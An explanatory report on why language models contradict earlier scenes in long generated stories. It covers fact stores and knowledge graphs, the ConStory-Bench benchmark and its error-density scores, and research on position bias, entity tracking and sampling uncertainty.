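# Keeping Long AI-Written Stories Consistent: Why Language Models Contradict Earlier Scenes, and How Knowledge Graphs and Other Fact Stores Help

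## How a long story is generated and what has to stay fixed

In automatic story generation, a computer program writes fiction. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026) traces the field back to SAGA II, a 1960 program that wrote short Western playlets by choosing at random among prepared branches. In 1973, Klein and colleagues generated murder mysteries with a program that maintained a network of the story's characters and objects and the relations between them.

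Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, write far more fluent prose than these earlier systems but keep no such network. They can now produce stories of tens of thousands of words, but those stories contain contradictions. A traveller crosses an ocean by train, a scar moves from one hand to the other, or a character acts on a secret that nobody has told her. These errors break narrative consistency, the agreement of new events with facts that the story has already established. Much recent research tries to prevent them by giving the model a structured record of those facts alongside the prose, often a network similar to Klein's.

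### One token after another

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes this process as a loop. For each position i, the model computes P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁), the probability of every possible token given all the tokens before it. A program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

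Suppose the text so far ends "Ines put the brass key in the". The model assigns some probability to each of the words "drawer", "lock" and "box", and "drawer" is sampled. That word then becomes part of the input for later tokens, just like text the user typed. But the text is the only lasting record of where the key is. If the model has to mention the key again when that sentence is not in its input, it can only produce a likely location, which may be wrong.

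The context window limits how much text can be in the input at once. Anthropic's Claude documentation page *Context windows* defines it as all the text the model can refer to while generating a response, including the response itself. Most current Claude models have a window of one million tokens and can write up to 128,000 tokens in a single request. Anthropic equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million tokens is about 2,500 pages, easily enough for a whole novel. However, accuracy and recall decline as the window fills, according to the documentation.

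### From a single call to an outline and scenes

The simplest way to get a long story is direct generation, in which the model writes everything in one call. Even the length is hard to control with this method. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, asked two models for stories of 10,000 words, perhaps a tenth of a novel, and accepted anything within 20% of the target. Only 21% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's first attempts were within that range, compared with 74% of GPT-5.6 Luna's.

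Most systems for longer work therefore plan before they write. In *Text-to-Text Automatic Story Generation*, a survey of 57 papers, Ma, Susilo and colleagues (2026) single out a 2022 framework by Yang and colleagues that expanded a premise into a detailed plan, then drafted, revised and edited the story with GPT-3. Its outlines were often too vague for longer texts, so the same group's 2023 system repeatedly broke outlines down into more detailed ones. In Wan and Chen's version, the model first writes an outline with a title, a description and a target word count for each chapter, then writes the chapters one at a time, in order. They plan ten chapters for a story of 10,000 words and forty for one of 100,000. Other systems write in smaller units. In this report, "scene" means whatever a system writes in one step.

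An outline settles the large events and little else. It may specify that Ines hides a key, but the detail that she hides it in a drawer is added only when the model writes the scene. An outline fixed beforehand cannot carry that detail into later scenes, which is Wan and Chen's main objection to relying on outlines alone. The model therefore needs another way to access the earlier prose.

### The key in the drawer

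A small invented story shows what is at stake.

| Scene | Time and place | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lisbon, 1925, Monday | Ines, who has a scar on her left hand, puts a brass key in a drawer. |
| 2 | Lisbon, that night | Tomas secretly moves the key into a hollow book. |
| 3 | Lisbon, Tuesday | Ines goes to fetch the key. |
| 4 | New York, seven days away by ship | Ines arrives. |

The part about the key is based on an example in *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), which presents a memory system for fiction called NarraWorld. In that example, a man named Leo leaves a key in a desk drawer, and Mara moves it into a hollow book while he is away.

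Suppose the model has written the first two scenes and is about to write scene 3. The system can put both scenes into the context window whole, which loses nothing and is enough for a story this short. But the amount of text the model has to read grows quickly with the story's length. In a story of forty chapters of 2,500 words each, the model would read 97,500 words of earlier prose to write the last chapter. Over all forty calls, it would read nearly two million words to write a hundred thousand.

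A rolling summary is much shorter. After every scene, the model rewrites a free-text account of the story so far, which takes roughly one extra call. After scene 2 it might read: "Ines hid a key at home, but Tomas has secretly moved it." This summary omits the scar because nothing yet depended on it. According to Wan and Chen, summaries typically lose details like this, which seem minor when the summary is written but turn out to matter in a later chapter. They add that exact facts can change unnoticed from one version to the next.

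Retrieval means searching the stored material and showing the model only what seems relevant to the coming scene. The search may match words or similarity of meaning. A search for "Ines" and "key" could easily rank the passage from scene 1 first, and that passage places the key in the drawer. Saifullah, Kornmaier and colleagues (2026) note in *Narrative World Model* that a relevant passage may give an object's position from before it moved. In scene 3, Ines would then go to the drawer, as she should, but she would find the key there, which is impossible because it has been moved.

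The remaining route is a fact store, a structured record kept outside the prose. After each scene, a program, usually with a language model's help, extracts what has changed and updates the record. Before the next scene, it retrieves the entries relevant to that scene. A system can use any combination of these routes. In *Guiding Generative Storytelling with Knowledge Graphs*, Pan, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) give the model a running summary, the full text of the previous scene and a selection from a fact store.

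### The story state and four kinds of fact

A fact store records the story state, which is everything true in the story at a given point. Wan and Chen's system records each character's current location, goal, relationships, knowledge, possessions and physical or emotional condition. Other systems divide the state into categories. *ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates a static memory, which includes world rules and character attributes, from a dynamic memory of events, relations, times and the present condition of people and objects. NarraWorld separates facts about the world from each character's beliefs. Combining the two divisions gives four kinds of fact.

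| Kind of fact | In the Ines story | What may change it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attribute | The scar is on Ines's left hand. | Nothing, in the ordinary course of the story |
| Changing condition | The key is in the drawer, later in the hollow book. | Any event that acts on the person or object |
| Rule of the world | No railway crosses the Atlantic; the voyage takes seven days. | Nothing, unless the story sets up a different world |
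| Character's belief | Ines thinks the key is in the drawer. | Something the character sees, hears or works out |

Whether a fact is treated as fixed or changing is a matter of convenience. Ines's scar can be a fixed fact, but a story that included how she got it would treat it as a condition with a beginning. Several systems also list what readers have been led to expect but have not yet been given, such as an explanation of what the key opens.

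### Triples and graphs

The commonest way to write down a single fact is a triple of subject, relation and object: "key, is in, drawer". A set of triples that share subjects and objects forms a knowledge graph, in which the people, places and things are nodes and the relations are labelled lines, or edges, between them. Pan and colleagues attach a short description to each entry as well. After scene 2, the Ines story gives a graph with seven edges:

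```
left hand <--has scar on-- INES --believes--> (key, is in, drawer)
                            |
                          is in
                            v
                          LISBON
                            ^
                          is in
                            |
                          TOMAS --believes--> (key, is in, hollow book)


DRAWER <--is in-- KEY --is in--> HOLLOW BOOK
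  (scene 1 until        (from the move
   the move in           in scene 2)
   scene 2)
```

The graph has two features that plain triples lack. One is that each edge from the key has a validity interval, the stretch of the story during which the fact holds. Without these intervals, the graph would place the key in the drawer and in the book at once. If the program deleted the old edge, the graph would be right about the present, but a character who remembered the key being in the drawer on Tuesday would seem to remember something that never happened. So NarraWorld keeps the earlier state with its validity interval and adds the new one.

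The belief edges point to whole triples. By the end of scene 2, the triple "key, is in, drawer" is false, but it is true that Ines believes it. For scene 3, a program would retrieve the edges connected to Ines and the key. The model needs to know where Ines thinks the key is so that it has her open the drawer, and where the key actually is so that she finds the drawer empty.

### Three errors

The model might then continue badly. In scene 3, Ines walks straight to the hollow book and takes out the key. In scene 4, she steps off a train in New York, and a porter notices the scar on her right hand.

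Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, give a definition that covers all these slips. Let F be the set of all statements that are true in the story, and φ one of them. Then φ is a continuity error if the remaining statements, F without φ, imply that φ is false. The scar is the plainest case. Without "the scar is on her right hand", the remaining statements put it on her left. The same reasoning could make the left hand the error, so a checker needs a convention about which passage to believe. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, which introduced the test collection ConStory-Bench, treat the earlier passage as true. Human authors make continuity errors too, as when Conan Doyle gave Dr Watson a war wound in the arm in one story and in the leg in the next.

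Counting the train as an error requires a wider definition, because nothing in the four scenes rules out a railway under the Atlantic. Ahuja and colleagues draw on the philosopher David Lewis's 1978 view that a fictional world resembles the reader's picture of the real one except where the story gives reason to think otherwise. Readers of a story set in Lisbon in 1925 therefore assume that no railway crosses the Atlantic. If scene 1 had mentioned a transatlantic tunnel, the train would not be an error. Pan and colleagues use a rail journey from Europe to the USA as an example of a geographical fault. Such a fault is hard to catch with a fact store filled only from the prose, because the prose may never have stated the rule that the train breaks. The sailing time is easier to check because the story gives it. If Ines leaves on Tuesday, she cannot arrive before the following Tuesday.

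The walk to the hollow book differs from both because the key really is there, and every statement about the key, the drawer and the book is true. But Ines has no way of knowing what Tomas did. In the corresponding example in *Shared Worlds, Private Minds*, an up-to-date memory causes the mistake by supplying the key's current location, and the model sends Leo directly to it. In the correct continuation, Leo looks in the drawer, finds it empty and asks Mara about the key. A fact store can therefore be accurate about the world and still lead the model into error, unless it also records who has learned what.

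The train error falls under ConStory-Bench's category of geographical contradictions, the scar error under appearance mismatches, and the walk to the book under knowledge contradictions.

### Contradictions and deliberate effects

Some conflicting statements in a story are deliberate. Liu and colleagues explain that narratology, the study of how narratives are built, distinguishes the fabula (the events in the order they happened) from the discourse (their presentation in the text) and from the act of narrating. A contradiction in the sense of the three errors is a flaw in the fabula, meaning that no course of events could make all the statements true. Lies, surprises and unreliable narrators work through the discourse or the act of narrating and leave the fabula consistent.

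If Tomas falsely tells Ines on Tuesday that nobody has been near the drawer, a fact store should record that he said it, and perhaps how it affects what Ines believes, but still list the key as being in the book. If an elderly Ines narrates the story and places the scar on her right hand, and her daughter corrects her, the reader learns something about Ines's memory from the mistake.

A surprise is the hardest of these to recognise, because at first it can look like an error. Suppose a fifth scene reveals that Ines stood behind the door on Monday night and watched Tomas move the key. Her walk to the hollow book then becomes a clue. Saifullah and colleagues record the order of events separately from the order in which the text reveals them, so the spying can be dated to Monday even though the reader learns of it later. But the sentence in scene 3 is the same whether it is a clue or an error,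 and a checker that has read only that far cannot tell which it is. Even reading the complete story does not settle every case. The ConStory-Bench checker is given the whole text but has only two verdicts, consistent or contradictory, and Li and colleagues concede that it does not distinguish surprise endings or deliberately delayed information from true errors.

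## The contradictions models write: ConStory-Bench

ConStory-Bench measures how often models make errors like those in the Ines story. It consists of 2,000 writing prompts, a list of error types and a procedure for finding contradictions in the finished stories. Li and colleagues gave the prompts to 33 systems, most of them language models from 2025, and used another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, to search the results. They released the benchmark in March 2026 and published it that July in the Findings of ACL, the main conference on computational linguistics.

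### The prompts

The material for ConStory-Bench comes from seven public collections of stories and writing requests. Li and colleagues assigned each story to one of four tasks and used o4-mini to rewrite it as a request for 8,000 to 10,000 words. They then removed near-duplicates and weak prompts, partly by hand.

In the largest task, generation (751 prompts), the model gets only a minimal plot, such as one about a dog that has lived on table scraps and must switch to a strict diet. In continuation (432), the model continues a story from its opening. In expansion (422), it fills out a fairly complete outline, such as one about a pizza-shop manager who encounters moose on a late delivery in Alaska. In completion (395), it gets the beginning and the end and writes the middle.

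In all four tasks, the model makes up most of the details that it later has to remember. This is true even of the continuation task, because the published prompt contains no prose to continue. It only describes the opening scene, in which two players trick a teammate in an online shooting game.

### Nineteen kinds of error

| Category | Subtypes |
|---|---|
| Factual detail | Appearance, names, quantities |
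| Timeline and plot | Absolute time, duration, simultaneity, effects without causes, faulty causal logic, abandoned plot elements |
| Characterization | Memory, knowledge, fluctuating skills, forgotten abilities |
| World-building | Core rules, social norms, geography |
| Narrative style | Perspective, tone, style shifts |

The LLM judge searches each story for one category of error at a time, following instructions that describe every subtype. For each error, it quotes the offending passage and the passage it conflicts with, and gives a short explanation. A person can therefore look up both passages and decide whether they agree with the judge.

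Appearance mismatches are the easiest to recognise. In one test story, a man called Dorian has blue eyes, but eleven paragraphs later he and his twin have matching emerald eyes. Quantitative mismatches involve ages, distances, prices and group sizes, such as a crew of twelve that becomes fifteen although nobody has joined.

Time errors have several subtypes. An absolute time contradiction is a clash of dates or seasons, such as the example in the judge's instructions of a scorching July afternoon with heavy snow later the same day. If the story later described Ines's seven-day voyage as taking four days, the judge should report a duration contradiction. If it placed her in Lisbon and at sea on the same evening, that would be a simultaneity contradiction.

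Under geography, the judge looks for places that move, distances that change and travel times that do not fit the distance. These are mostly contradictions between two passages of the story, so the judge has as much trouble with unstated rules of the world as a fact store filled only from the prose. The benchmark also counts some contradictions of real-world facts, as in another of its examples, where a lady in Victorian London takes an iPhone out of her purse.

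A memory contradiction occurs when a character forgets someone she knows or recalls something that never happened. The published example of a characterization error is less convincing than the one about Dorian's eyes. According to the judge, a narrator claims to have been hitchhiking for a decade and later says six years. But the narrator actually says the hitchhiking began "a full decade before the millennium turned", so six years is correct if the story takes place in 1996.

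Knowledge contradictions matter most for fact stores that record beliefs, but ConStory-Bench covers them only briefly. Most of its instructions for this subtype are about education and historical period, such as medieval characters using modern vocabulary. Only one line covers information that a character could not have had access to, and it ties that information to the character's background. Ines's walk to the hollow book would have to be classified under that line.

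The subtypes also overlap. A wrong age can count as a quantity or duration error, and an impossible journey as a duration or geography error.

### From errors to scores

A longer story has more room for errors, so a plain count would penalise the models that write at the requested length. Li and colleagues therefore use the consistency error density (CED), the number of errors per 10,000 words:

```
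CED of one story = errors / (words / 10,000)
```

A story with two errors in 8,000 words has 2 / 0.8 = 2.5 errors per 10,000 words. A model's score is the average over all its stories, and lower is better.

Wan and Chen report that the released code counts each error subtype at most once per story. If Dorian's eyes and Ines's scar both changed in the same 8,000-word story, the code would record one appearance error and a CED of 1.25. Because there are nineteen subtypes, the code can record at most nineteen errors in any story.

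The second is the averaging, which gives a short story as much weight as a long one. A single error in an 800-word story produces a CED of 12.5, the same as ten errors in 8,000 words. The worked example in the paper's appendix instead pools the stories, dividing total errors by total words. Its five stories contain six errors in 32,800 words, which gives 1.83, whereas averaging their separate scores gives 1.43. The published results seem to mix the two methods. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.37 errors and 8,929 words per story, which gives a pooled score of 0.414. Its five category scores add up to almost exactly that, but its overall score is 0.520, which fits an average over stories.

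CED has a blind spot that Li and colleagues point out themselves: a flawless story of 800 words and a flawless story of 8,000 both score zero. Nor does it allow for some prompts being harder than others. Their second measure, Group Relative Rank (GRR), compares the systems' stories prompt by prompt. Each story gets a value Q:

```
Q = words / (1 + errors)
```

For each prompt, the story with the highest Q ranks first. A system's GRR is its average rank over all prompts, so a lower GRR is better.

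This formula rewards length heavily. A 9,000-word story with one error has a Q of 4,500, so it outranks a flawless 4,000-word story. That may suit a user who asked for 9,000 words, but it means GRR measures both consistency and how well a model follows the length request.

### The models of 2025

The table shows twelve of the 21 systems in the main results of Li and colleagues.

| System | CED | Average words | GRR |
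|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 0.113 | 9,050 | 3.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.305 | 5,584 | 7.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 8,929 | 4.90 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.528 | 4,949 | 8.45 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.537 | 6,237 | 6.39 |
| LongWriter-Zero | 0.669 | 13,393 | 5.45 |
| Grok 4 | 0.670 | 2,765 | 13.38 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 1,241 | 17.59 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.300 | 3,227 | 13.32 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 1.355 | 2,447 | 14.67 |
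| MiniMax-M1 | 3.447 | 1,442 | 18.07 |
| LongAlign-13B | 3.664 | 1,624 | 18.88 |

GPT-5 is well ahead on both measures. It averaged 0.09 reported errors per story, or about one error in every eleven stories. GPT-4o also averaged 0.09, but its CED is higher because its stories were only a seventh as long. The models at the other end mostly wrote very little. LongWriter-Zero, which was trained for long output, has more than twice Gemini's error density but ranks well above it on GRR because its stories are more than twice as long.

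Few systems wrote stories as long as the prompts asked for. About two thirds of the stories by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran to 8,000 words or more, but only 2% of Gemini's did. Part of the ranking therefore compares stories of novelette length with stories of a few pages. Dividing the number of contradictions by story length does not make the two equally difficult, because a story of a few pages has far less earlier text to contradict.

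All these numbers depend on which errors o4-mini detected. In a separate test, it missed nearly half of the errors that the researchers had planted, so the true densities are probably higher. Using an LLM-based story system does not guarantee a better score. DOME, which keeps a knowledge graph, scored 1.033.

### Which errors dominate

Errors in factual details are the largest category for 15 of the 21 systems, and errors in timeline and plot are the largest for the other six. The two categories together make up about 85% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors. Most models make few errors of narrative style.

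Wan and Chen break down the contradictions more finely for 10,000-word stories that two newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, wrote by direct generation. They used the 100 prompts from the benchmark's generation task, but counted every reported contradiction instead of every subtype. They also used a different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with modified instructions. The table gives contradictions per 10,000 words for the subtypes described above.

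| Subtype | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 1.56 | 1.55 |
| Memory | 1.10 | 0.82 |
| Duration | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Appearance | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Geography | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Absolute time | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Simultaneity | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Knowledge | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| All 19 subtypes | 9.29 | 7.96 |

The two models come from different companies but make much the same kinds of mistakes. Contradictions about numbers are the most common, at between a sixth and a fifth of the total. That is encouraging for fact stores, since an age or a headcount is easy to record and look up. Knowledge contradictions hardly appear, but we can't tell from the counts whether models rarely let characters act on other people's secrets or a judge with these instructions rarely notices when they do.

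CED also varies by task. In Li and colleagues' breakdown, 21 of the 33 systems have their highest CED in open-ended generation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 0.670 in generation and 0.387 in continuation, and GLM-4.6 scores 0.785 and 0.311. GPT-5 is an exception, with 0.110 in generation and 0.188 in completion.

Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to the lack of prior context. A model that starts from almost nothing has to invent the characters, the rules and the chain of events, and it can contradict any of them. This is plausible, but the comparison is not a controlled experiment. The researchers assigned stories to tasks by structure and content, so the generation prompts may describe stories that are harder to keep consistent.

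### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published ConStory-Bench results for GPT-6, Claude 5 or Gemini 4, the newest generation of models in late 2026. The benchmark's leaderboard, by Li and colleagues, is marked as last updated on 5 March 2026. Results for models from earlier in 2026 come only from small tests in papers about story-writing systems, which use the models as baselines.

*MUSE* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the strongest of these models. The paper describes a system that plans stories according to the theories of the screenwriting teacher Robert McKee, and its baselines are models that wrote directly from 38 of the benchmark's prompts. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, GPT-5.5 had a CED of 0.067, GPT-5.4 of 0.193, Claude Opus 4.7 of 0.199 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 of 0.520. If the stories were about 9,000 words long, GPT-5.5 made two or three errors in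 total across the 38 stories, and Opus 4.7 made about seven. The ranking of models this close could easily change with another set of prompts.

ConWriter, by a separate team (Li and colleagues), kept o4-mini as the judge but tested only 20 stories per setting. With a minimum length of 12,000 words, direct generation gave a CED of 0.204 for GPT-5, 0.079 for the much smaller GPT-5.4-nano and 0.660 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These scores correspond to roughly five, two and sixteen errors across the 20 stories. The three-error difference between GPT-5 and the nano model is too small to show that the nano model is more consistent.

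Wan and Chen also tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash and found a CED of 6.2, even when counting subtypes as the original code does. That is more than nine times the ConWriter figure for the same model. The prompts explain part of the gap, because the ConWriter stories come from all four tasks. But on the five generation stories alone, the ConWriter figure is 1.32, still only about a fifth of 6.2, so the rest of the gap must come largely from the judge and its instructions. Human readers in *Shared Worlds, Private Minds*, the NarraWorld paper, confirmed five error subtypes in 36 benchmark stories, while the automatic judge reported eight, so their findings don't support the higher figure.

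A CED therefore means little outside the study that produced it. Within one study, with the same judge and prompts, it can still show whether one method does better than another, and later sections use it that way. If the judgments of o4-mini or Claude Sonnet 4.6 are accurate, contradictions have become rare in the best models' 9,000-word stories, but if DeepSeek-V4-Pro's are accurate, they remain common in stories by the models Wan and Chen tested.

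### Longer stories

Li and colleagues find that the number of errors grows roughly linearly with story length. They measure this with the correlation coefficient r, which is 1 when two quantities rise together in a perfect line and 0 when they have no linear relation. The correlation is 0.478 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.973 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

The second figure seems too high to be a correlation across individual stories. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp averaged 0.15 errors per story, so most of its stories had none, and counts that are mostly zero could hardly correlate so strongly with length. The coefficient was probably calculated from averages for groups of stories of similar length, which the paper's graph of the same data shows. If so, average error counts rise steadily with length, but length predicts little about any one story.

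If the number of errors grows in proportion to a story's length, error density stays the same. The ConWriter baselines, which used minimum lengths instead of leaving the length to the model, broadly fit this pattern. As the minimum rose from 3,000 to 6,000 to 12,000 words, GPT-5's CED went from 0.314 to 0.239 to 0.204, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's went from 1.066 to 0.642 to 0.660. With 20 stories at each length, these changes may be chance, but neither model had a higher density at 12,000 words than at 3,000.

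The measure stops working for much longer stories. Wan and Chen had DeepSeek-V4-Pro read complete stories that an early version of their system had written. The judge reported 3.7 contradictions per story at 20,000 words, 6.8 at 50,000 and 9.3 at 100,000, so the number reported per word fell by half from the shortest stories to the longest. Wan and Chen think this happened because a judge cannot list every contradiction in so long a text, not because the writing had improved. They now have the judge report only errors that surface in roughly the last 10,000 words, while still comparing those words with everything before them.

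### Errors that occur together

A story with one kind of error is somewhat more likely to have another. Across all the outputs, Li and colleagues find that errors of factual detail correlate with characterization errors (r = 0.304), world-building errors (0.255) and timeline errors (0.176). Errors of narrative style have almost no correlation with the rest. These correlations vary by model. In Kimi K2, the correlation between factual and characterization errors is 0.556, and in Claude Sonnet 4.5, style errors do correlate with factual ones (0.429).

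They interpret the correlations as a sign that these errors share an underlying cause, such as the model losing track of a character altogether. But the correlations are weak and have simpler explanations. The calculation mixes all the models, so a weak model that makes more errors of every kind would produce a positive correlation even without a common mechanism. A judge that files one wrong age under two categories would also produce one. Style errors may correlate less with the other types because a slip from "I" to "she" involves no stored fact.

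### The distance between a fact and its contradiction

For seven subtypes, Li and colleagues also measured where in the story the fact and the contradiction appear. They give positions as percentages of the story's length, averaged over eight models.

| Subtype | Fact | Contradiction | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 20.4% | 39.2% | 31.0% |
| Absolute time | 22.6% | 48.9% | 29.7% |
| Memory | 21.8% | 38.2% | 25.4% |
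| Quantity | 23.4% | 40.6% | 23.8% |
| Core rules | 23.7% | 39.4% | 23.4% |
| Names | 21.6% | 34.4% | 23.3% |
| Perspective | 13.7% | 12.2% | 4.7% |

Most of the contradicted facts appear in the first quarter of the story, and the contradictions follow before the halfway point. In a 9,000-word story, the average geographical contradiction comes about 2,800 words after the fact it contradicts, while the average confusion of perspective comes only about 420 words after. Checking the last page or two could catch confusions of perspective, but catching geographical contradictions requires access to information from several scenes back.

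The gaps are larger than the differences between the average positions. For geography, the average positions differ by 18.8 percentage points (20.4% and 39.2%), but the gap is 31.0 points. This can only happen if the passage listed as the contradiction comes before the passage listed as the fact in some pairs, so the judge evidently did not always follow the rule that the earlier passage is the true one. These reversals don't change the distance between the passages, but they make the average positions less reliable. Some of the averages also rest on very few cases. GPT-5 made only about five world-building errors of any kind in 1,990 stories, yet it counts as much as each of the other seven models.

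Even the longest of these gaps is short compared with a context window. When a model contradicts something it wrote 2,800 words earlier in the same call, the original sentence is still in its input. Li and colleagues found that two smaller models' next-token predictions were less certain in the contradictory passages than elsewhere, but predictions can be uncertain even when the relevant fact is in the input.

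## Why models contradict earlier scenes

When a model contradicts itself in direct generation, it has failed to use a fact that is still in its input, but in a system that writes scene by scene, the model may never have received the fact. Some of the causes that researchers have proposed apply to only one of these situations. Most of the experiments use lists, boxes or arithmetic problems instead of stories, so their results only partly apply to fiction.

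### Facts in the middle of a long input

To predict a token, a language model gives every earlier token a weight, called attention, which determines how much that token influences the prediction. Suppose an early scene says that Ines has a scar on her left hand. If the words "left hand" receive too little weight when the model describes the scar again, it may write "right hand".

The classic evidence comes from *Lost in the Middle* (2024), in which Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer. Models answered best when that document was at the beginning or end of the input and considerably worse when it was in the middle. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) summarises a common explanation, that tokens near either end receive high attention whether or not they are relevant.

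Current models do much better on this kind of test. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li et al., 2026) repeated it with twenty documents per question and five positions for the answer. On 500 English questions, accuracy at the best and worst positions differed by 6.8 percentage points for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, but by only 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. A difference of 2.1 points is about ten questions, and chance would produce some difference between the best and worst of five positions.

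Models still struggle with longer and more confusing inputs. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school mathematics problem either at the end or in the middle of up to 64,000 tokens of other text. When that text consisted of other problems with worked solutions, MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems at the end of the longest inputs and 8% of those in the middle. Three of the four newest models scored within six points of their end accuracy when the problem was in the middle, while MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 32 points lower. When the surrounding problems had no solutions, all four scored between 16 and 56 points lower in the middle than at the end.

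This experiment moved the question itself, so the model also had to work out which of many similar problems to solve. When the question was in the middle, 76% of the five older models' wrong answers matched the answer to a surrounding problem, compared with 22% when it was at the end. Much of the failure therefore came from confusing similar problems. The same could happen in fiction, where a model writing about six characters has to remember which eye colour belongs to each.

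A 9,000-word story is roughly 12,000 tokens, well within the range of these tests, but a 100,000-word novel is about twice as long as the longest input Zhang and colleagues used. Results also differ between models. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites earlier work in which some models favoured the beginning of the input and others the end.

The positions reported for ConStory-Bench do not establish whether the theory that models lose facts in the middle of a text is correct. Judging by the averages, when a story contradicts a quantity, the original fact is a little past the midpoint of the text written so far. This fits the theory, but a fact chosen at random from the earlier text would also be near the midpoint on average.

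### Facts that change

The key in the Ines story poses an extra difficulty because the text gives two locations for it and only the later one is correct. Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster introduced the standard test of whether models can track such changes in 2023. A model reads a description of the contents of seven boxes, then up to twelve operations that change them, and has to state what each box contains. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) points out that boxes no operation has touched are trivial, because the model can copy the initial description.

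*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) recounts that early models trained only on ordinary text failed completely on the boxes that had changed, even with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). GPT-3.5, whose training included a great deal of program code, was the first to succeed.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, investigated how a model arrives at a correct answer. They trained probes, simple classifiers that try to read a particular fact from a model's internal activity. At the end of a prompt such as "Box 1 contains the", probes on the model CodeLlama-13B identified whether an object was in box 1 with nearly 90% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. Probes for the location of every object, whichever box it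 was in, stayed below 30%, compared with about 12% for guessing. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model collects the relevant information from the text only when a question makes clear what is needed, rather than keeping a running record of all the boxes.

If the same is true of stories, the model doesn't update a record of the key's location from "drawer" to "hollow book" when Tomas moves it. It has to work out the location again whenever a sentence depends on it, and it can make a mistake each time. The models in this study are several years old, and newer ones may work differently.

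Models can follow a simple plot without a running record. Drożdż and Heilbron wrote short narratives from templates, in which up to four objects moved between up to four places. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, both from 2024, answered almost every question about the objects' final locations correctly. When 48 human participants had to name the location themselves, their accuracy fell from 87% on the simplest stories to 65% on the hardest they were given, though they had only 40 seconds to read each one. A current model should therefore easily track a key that moves once, at least in a short text.

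The more often a fact changes, the more trouble models have recalling its latest version. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models a stream of entries such as "visual art: Pollock" and, later, "visual art: Basquiat", then asked for the latest entry in each of 46 categories. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of entries per category rose from 3 to 400, and the wrong answers were mostly earlier entries. Telling the models to disregard the earlier entries barely helped.

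The difficulty of long lists doesn't seem to fully explain this. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) gave 39 models identical lists and asked for either the first or the latest entry in each category. Every model did better overall on the first entry. With 300 entries per category, average accuracy was 25% for the first and 3% for the latest. More than half of the wrong answers about the latest entry were older entries from the same category, and models almost never invented an entry. The gap varied widely between models. On a summary score with a maximum of about 188, OpenAI's o1 scored 186 for first entries and 22 for latest ones, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178 and 170.

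This is good evidence that outdated facts interfere with current ones, but such interference probably explains only a small part of the contradictions in ConStory-Bench. With three entries per category, which is closer to what happens to an object in a story, average accuracy was about 94% for both the first and the latest. The models' scores also don't match their consistency in fiction. GPT-5 scored 99 for latest entries, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each scored 124, yet GPT-5 had by far the lowest CED of the three. Many of the most common contradictions, such as those about eye colour, also concern facts that should not change at all.

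### Details chosen afresh

When a model first writes "she had a scar on her", nothing in the story determines whether the next words will be "left hand" or "right hand". The program draws one at random, and it has to draw again if a later call does not include that sentence. The chance that two independent draws differ is

```
P(different) = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + ... + pₖ²)
```

where p₁ to pₖ are the probabilities of the possible details. With two equally likely hands, the second draw contradicts the first half the time. If the model chooses the left hand with a probability of 0.9, the draws differ only 18% of the time. A model that gives nearly every heroine green eyes will therefore seem to remember eye colours well.

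Shannon entropy measures how undecided the model is at a given token:

```
H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + ... + pₖ log₂ pₖ)
```

Entropy is 0 bits when one token has a probability of 1, 1 bit when two tokens are equally likely, and 2 bits when four are. For the model that chooses the left hand with a probability of 0.9, the entropy is 0.47 bits.

In the ConStory-Bench study, Li and colleagues used two small open models to calculate entropy from the twenty most likely tokens at each position, then averaged the values over each passage.

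| Model | Whole text (bits) | Passages with errors (bits) | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 1.0734 | 1.2799 | 19.24% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 1.1438 | 1.2814 | 12.03% |

They infer that models err more often when less certain, and suggest that a writing system could check passages where entropy is high.

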